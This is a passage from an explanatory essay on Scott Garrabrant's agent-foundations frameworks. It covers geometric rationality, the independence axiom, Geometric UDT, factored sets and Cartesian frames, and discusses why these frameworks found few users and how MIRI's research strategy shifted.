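Closed Limelike Curves takes this distinction further, arguing that a couple that tosses a coin or follows a fairness rule is using a procedure, and that calling the results the couple's preferences is confusing. Such rules can be useful "second-best tools for governance", for example when people won't report their wishes honestly, but they aren't a rival account of rationality.

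In the same discussion, Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks a single person can reasonably treat their different kinds of preferences the way the couple treats Alice's and Bob's. If a person is partly a group, the argument about groups applies to them too. If not, Garrabrant's example shows how to share a decision but gives an individual no reason to violate the axiom.

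Bob and Alice could also agree on an insurance policy under which he more than makes up for her losses. Both could then be better off than with a coin toss or a reserved turn for Atlanta. Garrabrant accepted that people who can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate should maximize the sum of their utilities and then compensate whoever loses. He chose a lifelong move as his example because it wasn't obvious that full compensation would be possible. So his case is strongest for decisions that people can't settle with money.

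The choice of zero point matters here too, as it did when Ana and Ben split the cake. If you add 5 to all of Bob's utilities, the products for Atlanta and Boston become 18 and 14, so the couple prefers Atlanta even without California. With an 80% chance of California, they still choose Atlanta as the fallback, by 20.24 to 18.8, so their preference no longer reverses. Whether this couple violates independence therefore depends partly on the zero point, which their individual preferences don't determine, and Garrabrant's definition includes no rule for setting it.

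### Buchak and other ways to drop independence

Economists had studied utility theories without independence for decades. Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (1988) covers several, including weighted utility theory. The usual motive was the Allais paradox, not fairness. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because the two choices differ only in whether an 89% chance shared by both options pays $1 million or nothing. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, which defends the axiom, calls such preferences part of the standard objection to it.

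The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that preferences like these can be rational. In her risk-weighted theory, you rank the possible utilities from worst to best, *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ … ≤ *u*ₙ, and value a gamble at

$$u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{getting at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

You start with the utility of the worst result and add each possible gain in utility, weighted by a function *r* of the probability that you do at least that well. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain million is then worth 1 and the first gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so this person takes the million. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, so the same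 person takes the chance of $5 million, and the two choices together are the Allais preferences.

Buchak's theory is about how much risk one person is willing to take, while Garrabrant's is about what different people, or parts of a person, owe each other. In her theory, a gamble is never worth more than its best outcome, so it is irrational to strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Someone could therefore accept her case against independence and still reject Garrabrant's.

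Pruss (2023) also gives a newer argument for the axiom in *Independence axiom*, deriving it from several other principles. The first is roughly that replacing both parts of a lottery with better ones never makes the whole lottery worse. Alice and Bob violate this as well. Suppose their fallback becomes Boston instead of Atlanta, and the California job gets very slightly better. They consider each change an improvement on its own, but they like the resulting lottery less. Garrabrant would have to reject Pruss's principle too, for the same reason: the couple judge whole plans, and a change that improves one part can make the plan less fair.

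### The search for a weaker axiom

Garrabrant had a formula but no axioms to derive it from, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had for theirs. In *Concave Utility Question*, posted on 15 April 2023, he asked other forum members for help. He kept completeness, transitivity and continuity, and replaced independence with two weaker conditions. The first is that a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than the worse of the two. The second is that if A is better than B, any mixture of them with some chance of A is better than B.

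He wanted to know whether these axioms imply that some concave function represents the preferences. A function is concave if a mixture's value is always at least the weighted average of its parts' values. Such a function represents any geometrically rational preferences, so a positive answer would have given Garrabrant a theorem for a wider class of preferences that includes them.

AlexMennen soon found a counterexample to the original question, which also required the function to be continuous. In the counterexample, all lotteries are equally good except the one that gives a particular bad outcome with certainty, so the function's value jumps as soon as that outcome's probability falls below 1.

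Garrabrant cared more about concavity than about continuity, so he dropped the second requirement. The answer was still no. The counterexample has two outcomes, and the value of a lottery that gives the first a probability of *x* is

$$u(x) = \tfrac12 - \big(x-\tfrac13\big)^3\big(x-\tfrac23\big).$$

This curve satisfies all five axioms because it rises until *x* = 7/12 and then falls. It has the same value, 1/2, at *x* = 1/3 and *x* = 2/3, but it is flat at the first point and slopes downward at the second. Preferences determine only the order of the values, so you can stretch the scale to try to make the curve concave. A concave curve that is still rising after 1/3 can't be flat there, so you would have to stretch the scale infinitely at the value 1/2. But that would make the curve vertical at 2/3 and less steep afterwards, which is impossible for a concave curve.

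The axioms do imply the weaker result that, with a finite number of outcomes, some quasi-concave function represents the preferences. Quasi-concave means only that a mixture's value never falls below the lower of its parts' values. Garrabrant said he would still like axioms that lead to a concave function but doubted that any simple ones exist. So no theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's supports the formula.

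### Geometric UDT

Demski's *Geometric UDT* uses a product to fix a problem with updateless decision theory (UDT). Suppose we want to build a superintelligent machine and don't know whether human values favour puppies or rainbows. The machine initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%, and will find out which is true within seconds. Filling its universe with rainbows is worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true. If we use each hypothesis to value only the universe where it is true, the best policy is to find out which is true and act accordingly. That policy has an expected value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

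The problem arises with values that Diffractor named "nosy neighbors", which also count what happens in possible universes where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and nothing if the puppy hypothesis is, so its expected value is 100. The policy of finding out is still worth 95. An updateless machine will therefore make rainbows even after it learns that humans value puppies.

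Demski treats the choice as a bargain between hypotheses:

1. Divide the machine's prior beliefs into hypotheses, here puppies and rainbows.
2. Take as the fallback what an ordinary agent would do after updating on the evidence. It makes puppies in the puppy universe and rainbows in the rainbow universe, which is worth 90 by the puppy hypothesis and 100 by the rainbow hypothesis.
3. For every possible policy, calculate how much each hypothesis gains compared with the fallback.
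4. Choose the policy with the highest product of gains, without letting any hypothesis do worse than the fallback.

In Demski's example, anything that adds rainbows removes puppies, so neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, and the machine keeps the fallback. If rainbows made in the puppy universe counted double, ordinary UDT would still make only rainbows. Under the bargain, the machine would fill the rainbow universe with puppies and use a quarter of the puppy universe for puppies and the rest for rainbows. This is worth 112.5 instead of 90 by the puppy hypothesis, and 150 instead of 100 by the rainbow hypothesis.

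One commenter said that if both hypotheses really are nosy, always making rainbows is correct. Demski replied that this is true if "half puppies, half rainbows" describes what we want, but that if it describes our uncertainty about what we want, and we want puppies, the policy is an avoidable catastrophe. He then claimed that Geometric UDT is better by our true values, whatever they are. That is true compared with the fallback, which no hypothesis can do worse than under the bargain, but not compared with ordinary UDT. If our true values are rainbows, ordinary UDT gives us 200 in his example and the bargain gives us 100.

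Demski admits that the method fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so no permitted policy can benefit either, and the product is always zero. The machine then has no reason to make even a change that would help all the other hypotheses. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no policy can improve on the fallback for all of them. He suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but he doesn't say how to choose it.

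Demski also calls the connection with Garrabrant's work "a bit weak". The policy that results from the bargain maximizes expected utility for some set of prior probabilities, though not for the machine's actual ones. Demski therefore uses the product without giving up the independence axiom.

### Other uses

StrivingForLegibility did the most to develop the mathematics for groups. Let *u*ᵢ be each member's utility, shifted so that it is never negative, and let the weights *ψ*ᵢ add up to 1. The group maximizes

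$$\prod_i u_i^{\psi_i}.$$

An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. StrivingForLegibility proved that every Pareto-optimal outcome maximizes this product for some choice of weights. If everyone's utility is above zero, you can choose the weights so that no other outcome gives as large a product.

The product also responds smoothly to the weights. If Ana and Ben share $100 and value each dollar equally, lowering Ana's weight from 0.51 to 0.49 costs her $2. With a weighted sum, the same change costs her the full $100. This is a practical advantage, but the theorem doesn't determine which weights are fair for a group. Since every Pareto-optimal outcome fits some choice of weights, you can describe almost any efficient agreement as geometric after the fact.

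Others applied the ideas to everyday life. Neyman (2022), in *Solving for the optimal work-life balance with geometric rationality*, took up Garrabrant's bargain between doing good and playing games across different possible worlds. A reader was confused about which other lives to compare one's own with, and the terms of the bargain depend on the answer. *Does internal bargaining and geometric rationality explain ADHD & OCD?* suggests that self-control is successful bargaining between parts of the mind.

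A December 2024 post, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, borrows an example from Garrabrant that doesn't depend on fairness. Suppose some people in an economy care a lot about a possible event and spend money preparing for it. If it doesn't happen, they have less money and influence than they would have had otherwise. So adding a chance of the event changes the economy's preferences for the case where it doesn't occur, which violates independence. The post treats economies only as a possible example of a stable system that isn't an expected-utility maximizer. In 2026, *On The Independence Axiom* compared the axiom to Euclid's assumptions about flat space and argued for dropping it to see what decision theory results.

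*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* is the most thorough attempt to rebuild the theory. Its author found Garrabrant's explanation hard to follow and started from a Nash bargain between two agents. He agrees with Alice and Bob's choice but says nobody can prove that giving up independence is right. He also notes that the AI researcher Richard Ngo cites Garrabrant's posts in his own work on agents made of smaller agents.

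The author wanted to go further than Garrabrant, who accepted ordinary expected-utility maximizers as the smallest parts. He tried to build a thermostat for the human body from two simple parts that bargain. One scores a temperature of *T* degrees Fahrenheit as *T*, and the other scores it as 197.2 − *T*. The product of the scores is highest at 98.6, normal body temperature. But below 0 or above 197.2 degrees, one of the scores is negative, so that part would refuse to bargain and the thermostat would stop working.

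## How far did each framework build on the one before?

Garrabrant's four frameworks share very little mathematics. A later theory can build on an earlier one by taking up a problem it left open, or just by carrying over a habit of thought. The strongest evidence of building is reuse of the earlier theory's theorems and definitions, but Garrabrant rarely reused them. More often he finished a theory, decided that it took something important for granted, and started again from there.

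### How Garrabrant works

In his 2021 interview with Filan, Garrabrant described this method as a limited kind of reductionism. When a concept matters but its pieces don't fit together, he goes down one step to see what it is made of, without trying to get down to the atoms. He gave the example of decision theory, where decisions are important but the edge cases suggest that the concept of a decision rests on something hacky.

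Garrabrant wasn't sure this would help with AI risk. Sometimes he thought his work on embedded agency wouldn't be useful and that he should do something else. At other times he looked at a more practical proposal and ran into the same questions. His example was Evan Hubinger's work on myopia, which means getting an AI system to optimise locally without looking far ahead. Filan suggested building a system that cares only about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant replied that people can't in general tell what a system is optimising for by looking at it, so they couldn't check whether it cared about anything later. He had offered myopia as a case where he needed a better notion of time, but then said he had really wanted a better account of counterfactuals and of where the agent ends.

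Garrabrant had spent most of the previous year thinking alone, because he had sometimes made the mistake of averaging his views with those of the people around him. He also keeps using ideas he knows are wrong, as long as they lead to good ones, and if correcting one makes it less fruitful, he undoes the correction. He once wrote a blog post applying the colour wheel from the card game Magic: The Gathering to AI safety.

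### From logical induction to Cartesian frames

A logical inductor posts prices each day, and the theorems describe what happens as the days go by. The theory takes this sequence of days as given. Garrabrant told Filan that logical induction puts everything on top of time, and "I don't know what time is yet", so he felt he had to go back and reinvent everything. He said Demski was taking logical induction more seriously than anybody else and doing a lot of work in the field that grew out of it. Demski has continued that work, and his 2025 work on trust also assumes a sequence of days, since it includes a rule that makes today's price the average of tomorrow's possible prices.

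The change lasted. Garrabrant writes in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) that he has avoided placing systems in linear time in basically all his thinking since 2016. Logical induction had left open the problem of deriving an order in time from something else. Cartesian frames were his first published attempt to do this, using the difference between what an agent can observe and what it can control.

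Cartesian frames don't reuse the mathematics of logical induction. A frame has no sentences, prices, traders or probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues took their calculus from Chu spaces. The frames build more directly on the survey of embedded agency that Garrabrant wrote with Demski. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) cites that survey for the complaint that traditional models treat agent and environment as basic, with a simple and stable relation between inputs and outputs. A second complaint in the 2020 post is that those models divide the world into variables in one fixed way.

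### From Cartesian frames to factored sets

Garrabrant applied that second complaint to causal graphs in 2021. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, he said Pearl was "kind of cheating" by inferring causes from a probability distribution over a given collection of variables, since the inferred causes depend heavily on the choice of variables.

His other starting point was a fault he found in frames. A frame has a function from *A* × *E* to the possible worlds, where *A* contains the agent's options and *E* the environment's. When Garrabrant finished the theory in late 2020, it bothered him that he had treated both the function and the product as basic. He knew how to break the function down into a relation between pairs and worlds, with the condition that each pair has exactly one world. He wanted to break down the product in the same way, so he looked for conditions that would capture how any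 option in *A* can go with any option in *E*.

He began with pairs of questions whose answers can occur in every combination, but the hidden number from the start of this account shows why he needed a stricter condition. You can ask whether 0, 1, 2 or 3 is small or large, even or odd, and inner (1 or 2) or outer (0 or 3). For any two of these questions, all four combinations of answers are possible. But suppose size and parity are the basic factors. If you change the size of 0 and keep its parity, you get 2, so the answer to "inner or outer?" changes as well. Orthogonality requires that two questions have no factor in common, so "small or large?" and "inner or outer?" are not orthogonal.

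Frames rely on category theory, the general study of objects and the maps between them, but Garrabrant presented factored sets as combinatorics, the subject of his doctorate. He had worked out much of a categorical version too, but he kept changing it and wasn't getting anything finished. Using combinatorics also meant that readers needed fewer prerequisites. A factorization is a way of writing a set as a product of factors. A set of four elements has four factorizations and a set of eight has 1,681. He was shocked that this sequence of counts was missing from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which had over 300,000 entries. Since he doesn't consider himself scholarly, he used the encyclopedia as an objective test of whether the idea was new. The test is weak, because people can study a structure for years without counting it, but the result suggests that he wasn't drawing on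 an established theory.

The two frameworks are still easy to connect. In any finite frame where the agent and the environment each have at least two options, the pairs in *A* × *E* form a factored set with two factors, and the question "which world results?" groups those pairs by world. The agent who knows whether it will rain has four options and faces two kinds of weather, so there are eight pairs, grouped into four worlds.

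### Untangling the loops

Factored sets also gave Garrabrant another way to approach time. Suppose a Go player predicts how a game will continue after a certain move, and plays the move because of that prediction. The prediction affects the move, which affects the game. But a good prediction also reflects how the game will go, and representing this with an arrow from the game back to the prediction creates a loop, which causal graphs don't allow. Around 2016, people working on decision theory were discussing what happens if the graphs can have loops.

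Garrabrant suspected that the loop comes from confusing something with a coarser version of itself. In a factored set, a coarse question never comes later than a finer version of it. For example, any factors that determine every move of the game also determine who wins. If the prediction is a coarse description of the game, it can come before the game without any arrow running backwards.

Filan objected that a player's prediction isn't an exact function of the real game, because predictions can be wrong. Garrabrant agreed, and admitted that he was avoiding his real disagreement with Pearl. He doesn't think variables are real beyond the information they contain, so if two variables always agree, he sees no sense in asking which of them a third depends on. He added that a useful high-level model may treat two things, such as two calculators, as exactly related even when they aren't.

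### What happened to subagents

In the theory of frames, *C* is a subagent of *D* if *C* affects the world through *D*. Garrabrant told Filan that this means roughly that *D* screens off *C* from the world: once you know what the larger agent does, learning what the smaller one does tells you nothing more about the world. In a factored set, *C* and *D* are partitions that represent the two agents' choices, *W* is a partition that represents what you care about, and the definition becomes

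$$C \perp W \mid D,$$

which means that *C* and *W* are orthogonal once you know the answer to *D*.

If Ana decides about an umbrella and Ben about a raincoat, the team's choice includes Ana's. Once you know the team's choice, you can't learn anything new from hers, so she is a subagent of the team whatever *W* is.

The definition also covers members whose thoughts don't all show up in the team's output. Suppose a shop's staff argue privately about what to charge, and customers see only the price. Sales depend on the price and on demand, and demand has nothing to do with the argument. Once you know the price, knowing what the staff said doesn't help you predict sales, so their discussion counts as a subagent of the shop.

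But you can swap *C* and *W* in the formula without changing its meaning. If you learn nothing more about sales from the argument, you also learn nothing more about the argument from sales. In that case, the customers' purchases are also a subagent of the shop if you care about the argument. The original definition wasn't symmetric in this way, and Garrabrant conceded that the translation might have lost something. The translation also has no obvious place for the driver who gives up the country road, because a partition must give an answer in every world, including those where she takes that road.

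Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would remove the symmetry. Garrabrant said it could, but he saw no good reason to add a restriction, since he was trying to avoid deciding what counts as an agent.

That left him more confused about agency than before. He had usually thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's modelling and optimisation, as when the prospect of eating dinner makes you drive to the shop. This view made less sense to him once he had a better theory of real time. He hoped that an agent could be something for which different notions of time give different orderings, because conditioning on an event can change the order of things in a factored set.

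Suppose there are four independent factors: a coin toss, rain, wind and fog. If the coin lands heads, a display shows whether it is raining, and if it lands tails, the display shows the wind and fog. The question "is it rainy, and is it windy?" depends only on rain and wind, while the display depends on all four factors, so the weather question comes before the display. Given heads, however, the display depends only on rain, while the weather question still depends on rain and wind, so the display comes first. The order reverses even though the example contains no agent. Garrabrant's idea, which he called a vague hope, would therefore need a further condition to tell agents from displays.

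### The translations that appeared

In May 2021 Garrabrant's list of planned applications included embedded observations, "counterfactability", a successor to Cartesian frames, and "logical causality from logical induction". The last would have formally linked factored sets to his first framework. He defined a subagent in the interview with Filan and said he could also define observation, but didn't explain how. A post called *Counterfactability* followed. Neither a complete successor to Cartesian frames nor the work on logical causality seems to have appeared.

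*Boundaries vs Frames* contains the fullest published translation of the frame itself. Garrabrant wrote it partly in response to Andrew Critch, his co-author on logical induction, who was developing a theory of the boundaries around living things. In Garrabrant's version, a frame factors the set of possible states into an inside and an outside. If the boundary has some thickness, the two sides share it, and they are orthogonal only once you know its state. For example, take a row of five cells, each black or white. The agent occupies cells 1 to 3 and the environment cells 3 to 5. Each side has eight possible states, but they must agree about cell 3, so only 32 of the 64 pairs are possible. For either colour of cell 3, the other cells are free, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. In general, if *B* is the set of boundary states, the set of possible states is

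$$S \cong \bigsqcup_{b \in B} A_b \times E_b,$$

where *A*_b and *E*_b contain the inside and outside states that agree with *b*. This is real reuse of a definition, conditional orthogonality, although Garrabrant warned that he was using the concepts of factored sets only roughly.

He had wanted to use factored sets to discover the one true factorization underlying the world, but by then he no longer expected things to be that simple. For example, you can factor the numbers 0 to 3 by size and parity, or by size and position, and no finer factorization includes both. This change of mind brought him closer to the view behind frames, which had always allowed many divisions of the same world. He still said in the comments that he cared more about developing factored sets than frames. He added that factored sets were wrong in one respect, because they can't represent the direction in which things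 are entangled. The symmetric definition of a subagent can't represent it either.

### Does geometric rationality belong to this line?

Geometric rationality has a plausible link to logical induction, since both combine many partial viewpoints, each with a stake it can lose. Garrabrant told Filan that a large part of logical induction is that no single opinion has to answer every question. Traders may specialise and stay out of areas they can't model. A year later he defended Kelly betting as a way to respect one's "epistemic subagents", the possible selves or hypotheses that each own a share of one's money.

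A market of Kelly bettors and a logical induction market can settle on the same price. The two Kelly bettors from the earlier example have $100 each, and one thinks heads is 60% likely while the other thinks it is 10% likely. If they bet only with each other on a ticket that pays $1 on heads, they settle on a price of 35 cents, the average of their beliefs. If a logical induction market has just two traders, who order 0.6 − *p* and 0.1 − *p* shares at price *p*, their orders cancel when 0.7 − 2*p* = 0, which also gives a price of 35 cents.

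After heads, the Kelly bettors have about $171 and $29, again in line with Bayes' rule, and the price of the next ticket rises to about 53 cents. A trader's winnings let it take larger risks, but it doesn't have to. The two traders keep placing the same orders, so their price stays at 35 cents. The second trader loses about 16 cents each time the answer is yes, and the price moves towards 60 cents only when that trader's budget is nearly gone.

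The reasons for the stakes differ as well. Logical induction gives traders budgets to make a proof work, and it isn't unfair to a trader if it goes broke. In Garrabrant's argument for Kelly betting, the shares are a matter of fairness. A trader also follows a fixed rule, so a Cartesian frame would represent it as having only one option. The subagents in geometric rationality have their own goals or beliefs, which Cartesian frames leave out. Geometric rationality therefore shares a way of thinking with logical induction, but Garrabrant's posts don't use logical induction's criterion or theorems.

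Geometric rationality takes its mathematics from work older than logical induction. Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation* (2022) restates Kelly betting, Nash bargaining and the log score in one notation. On the page that collects the geometric rationality series, Garrabrant describes the posts as relatively self-contained, with common themes.

Geometric rationality doesn't seem to have a formal connection to factored sets either. The closest link is the earlier example in which you learn that a number's size and parity are independent. Your adjusted beliefs are a probability distribution that factorizes over size and parity, but you don't need histories or orthogonality to find them.

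Cartesian frames and geometric rationality both reflect Garrabrant's distrust of any theory that depends on one fixed way of dividing up the world. A Cartesian frame lets you move the line between agent and environment. In his work on geometric rationality, Garrabrant recommended Kelly betting partly because the total bet stays the same wherever you draw the lines between bettors.

| Step | Theorem or definition reused | Open problem taken up | Habit of thought carried over |
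|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction to Cartesian frames | None found | Logical induction takes time for granted | Little |
| Cartesian frames to finite factored sets | Subagent, in a translated and symmetric form | Frames take the product *A* × *E* for granted | Refusing to start from a fixed list of variables |
| Logical induction to finite factored sets | None found; Garrabrant planned work on logical causality | Time, and agents that predict themselves | Little |
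| Logical induction to geometric rationality | None found | None clear | Combining partial viewpoints that each have a stake |
| Cartesian frames to geometric rationality | None found | None clear | Distrust of fixed boundaries |
| Finite factored sets to geometric rationality | None found | None clear | Little |
| Finite factored sets to factored space models, the clearest direct successor | History, orthogonality and the main theorem | Variables that are exact functions of others | Treating every function of the factors as a variable |

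## Why did the frameworks find few users outside a small circle?

Four frameworks by one author are a small sample, but they differ enough to help test explanations for their low uptake. If an explanation is right, the frameworks it fits best should have had the fewest users. This comparison can show that a single cause isn't enough, but it can't prove that any cause is the right one. Garrabrant and his colleagues commented on some of the explanations, and the rest are inferences.

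| | Logical induction | Cartesian frames | Finite factored sets | Geometric rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone run it? | Only in principle | Yes, for small tables | Yes, for small examples | Yes, often with a pocket calculator |
| What could outsiders use instead? | Little, for logical uncertainty | Game theory and standard models of agents | Causal graphs | Kelly betting, Nash bargaining, expected utility |
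| How did it come out? | Long paper and a conference version | Forum posts, then a paper | Talk and posts, then a paper | Forum posts |
| What mathematics does it need? | Logic, computability, fixed points | Some category theory | Sets and partitions | Logarithms |
| Who took it furthest? | Theorists at MIRI and universities | Two philosophers and Ramana Kumar | Matthias Mayer | Forum writers |

### Nothing to run

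Engineers can't use logical induction because the algorithm is far too slow. Nate Soares (2018), writing as MIRI's executive director in *2018 Update*, said that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. But impracticality doesn't explain which frameworks theorists chose to work on. Logical induction is the least practical of the four frameworks, and it drew the most work from universities. You can calculate a Kelly bet or a Nash bargain in a minute, yet few people have proved anything new about geometric rationality.

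The lack of a program probably hurt finite factored sets. Garrabrant told Filan that he had only a couple of proofs of concept for inferring an order in time from data, and he left it to others to write a program that would search for more. He also said the method makes most sense for a trial you can repeat an enormous number of times. Causal graphs have much the same limitation, but statisticians can use them with existing software.

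### Outsiders already had tools

Garrabrant himself found it hard to give up causal graphs. In the same 2021 interview, he mentioned an example where factored sets let him infer an order in time, but said he still pictured one of Pearl's graphs when he thought about it. He saw this as a bad sign, though not a very strong one, since the theory was new. In a graph, he could imagine blocking a path so that information no longer flowed along it. He couldn't picture conditional orthogonality as well, though its definition was shorter. Someone who already thinks in graphs would need a strong reason to switch.

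Causality researchers also have their own way to handle levels of detail, called causal abstraction. They build a separate causal model for each level and work out when the coarse model agrees with the detailed one. For the ball on the shelf, one model could cover the pixels and another could cover which side of the shelf the ball is on. A factored space is neater because it puts everything in a single model, but many people can manage without that. Economists already had the Nash solution and gain little from a new notation for it.

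This explanation fits three of the four cases quite well. Logical induction, for example, had the weakest competition and attracted the most academic work. Cartesian frames are the exception. No standard tool could determine when one agent is part of another, so frames should have found users more easily. But they led to less new mathematics than factored sets, which faced the strongest competitor.

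### Posts, preprints and the wrong venues

Garrabrant told Filan that everything he had released on factored sets was on LessWrong, and that he intended to keep posting there. MIRI's habits encouraged this. In 2018 Soares wrote that MIRI had been urging researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience and to treat exposition as a secondary priority. He also complained that AI had no venue where researchers could report becoming a little less confused. He thought he had done a bad job in his own academic papers of explaining what had confused him in the first place, and he apologised for it.

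Logical induction had a long paper and a conference version, while geometric rationality had neither. Publication seems to have mattered, but the difference in publication may have resulted from a difference in content. Garrabrant and his co-authors had theorems about logical induction that conference referees could check, whereas Garrabrant said he didn't have the maths for geometric rationality.

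Cartesian frames are a better test of whether a paper brings in users, because Garrabrant wrote one about them for philosophers, with two philosophers as co-authors. A paper may help, but this one doesn't seem to have brought in many others. Mayer, meanwhile, wrote two university theses on factored sets, even though the theory had first appeared as a talk and some forum posts.

### Difficulty, and a different kind of difficulty

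Logical induction has the hardest mathematics of the frameworks and geometric rationality the easiest, but theorists took up logical induction more, so mathematical difficulty was probably not the main obstacle. Geometric rationality was popular on LessWrong, where people applied it to their working lives and self-control, but it drew little formal work.

The notation put some readers off. Filan told Garrabrant that sets of sets of sets of sets became confusing after a while, and that he missed pictures. But Garrabrant said he could count on people at MIRI, and many others in AI safety, to pick up his new ideas quickly, partly because their shared background left less to explain. Outsiders may be just as good at mathematics and still not see why they would want to learn these frameworks.

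Soares wrote that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" when its staff said they were excited about logical induction. He also kept meeting readers who had badly misunderstood MIRI's motives after trying to work them out from its papers.

Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, thinks the type of research is part of the reason. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) explains that he wants to understand something in the real world, but his methods are almost entirely mathematical. Scientists ask which experiments he plans to run, and he has trouble imagining how an experiment could help. Mathematicians can study any axioms they like, while he is still looking for the right objects to study. People who expect either science or mathematics may not recognise what he is doing.

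Confusion about their purpose explains why the frameworks found few users better than hard notation does. But it doesn't explain the case of geometric rationality, because most people can see why you might want to avoid ruin or share a cake fairly. It more likely found few users because theorists had few exact problems to solve. Logical induction came with a precise criterion and some obvious gaps, and factored sets came with a list of open problems, two of which Mayer solved. When Garrabrant finally posed a precise question about axioms for geometric rationality, other forum members soon answered it, so people were able and willing to do the work once they had a question.

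### An author who kept moving on

Logical induction had five authors, but Garrabrant developed the later frameworks largely by himself, and told Filan that "isolation has been pretty good". He wanted to settle the basic definitions of factored sets so that he could stop thinking about them and build on them. He left most of the extensions for others to develop.

This probably hurt Cartesian frames the most, since Garrabrant was planning a successor to them within months. Anyone thinking of learning the theory then had good reason to wait for the next version, which never fully appeared.

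But Garrabrant moved on from logical induction too, and others kept working on it. Demski did so for years, as Mayer did with factored sets. Nobody did the same for frames, and geometric rationality had no thorough reconstruction until December 2025. In a field this small, one persistent person can turn a few scattered posts into a line of research, so some of the difference in how much the four frameworks were used may be luck.

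### A field that turned to language models

Researchers who want to make AI safer can now run experiments on language models. Altair says these are useful for other questions but not for his, because current models don't display the kind of agency he is trying to understand. A student can get results much sooner from experiments than from agent foundations, which probably drew people away from the field. The timing was especially bad for geometric rationality, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, only days after Garrabrant had posted most of the series.

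The dates also count against this explanation. Logical induction already had few users by then, more than six years after its release. The university work by Oesterheld and Conitzer and by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh came out in 2023 and 2024, and *Factored space models* followed in December 2024. If language models had been the main cause, academic interest should have fallen over this period.

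Garrabrant had also suggested a way to connect factored sets with neural networks. He explained it to Filan with a made-up concept called "grue". Suppose an object has a number, 0 or 1, and a colour, green or blue, and the two are independent. Call the object grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. If 80% of objects are green, then 80% of the 0s are grue but only 20% of the 1s are. Someone who describes objects by number and grueness will find that the two are not independent. But they can work out the colour from these, and colour is independent of number. Number and colour are then the better basic concepts, and grueness is derived from them.

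Garrabrant thought individual neurons might be like grueness, a misleading way to divide up what a network is doing. A statistical test for better concepts could then help people understand the network. Filan pointed out that finding good concepts isn't the same as finding the ones a system uses. Garrabrant didn't expect anyone to apply his mathematics directly, and said the idea was a side effect of his work on embedded agency. The turn to language models created a possible use for factored sets, but somebody would have had to build a working method for neural networks from very little, and nobody seems to have done so.

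### How MIRI changed course

MIRI published its first agent foundations agenda in 2014 and began a separate set of projects in 2017. Soares said the projects came from ideas that he, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed. One aim was to find a new basis for powerful AI that would be easier to understand and control than machine learning based on gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. The researchers tested their intuitions by writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

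Soares saw this as a new approach to the same sort of problem, and said that work on embedded agency would continue alongside it. The new projects could also use more people. He wrote that until then MIRI had only known how to speed up its research with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, and had needed recruits whose taste in research was extremely close to its own. MIRI's hiring therefore partly explains why the circle was small.

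In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He worried that a better understanding of AI might help people build more powerful systems before anyone could make them safe. He also said researchers thought more freely when they knew they wouldn't have to share their ideas. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including fewer recruits, less outside feedback and more difficulty raising money.

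MIRI allowed Garrabrant to publish all four frameworks, so secrecy can't directly explain their low uptake. Secrecy may still have made it harder for outsiders to see how the frameworks fitted into a larger programme, or to join in. Demski later wrote that secret research lacks the feedback of public research, which he thought slowed it down considerably.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed. Part of the reason was that they thought dangerous AI might arrive before such slow research could help.

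That verdict applied to the research MIRI had begun in 2017, not to agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named Cartesian frames as one of its two most interesting pieces of public work that year. The other was infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size over the next two years, but did not try to expand it.

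The larger change came in 2023, when MIRI turned to persuading the public and governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI. *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023) said MIRI would still support technical research, but it was "no longer our top priority". In its newsletter the following year, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers.

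Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. According to the newsletter, they had grown increasingly doubtful that this type of work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so quickly. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group, with MIRI handling donations reserved for its work, but they decided to part ways, while praising the team for "some stellar work".

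One reader asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI would drop research that could use the extra time. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he thought it was good that the work existed. Neither he nor the newsletter said that the mathematics was wrong or that too few people were using it.

### Working without MIRI

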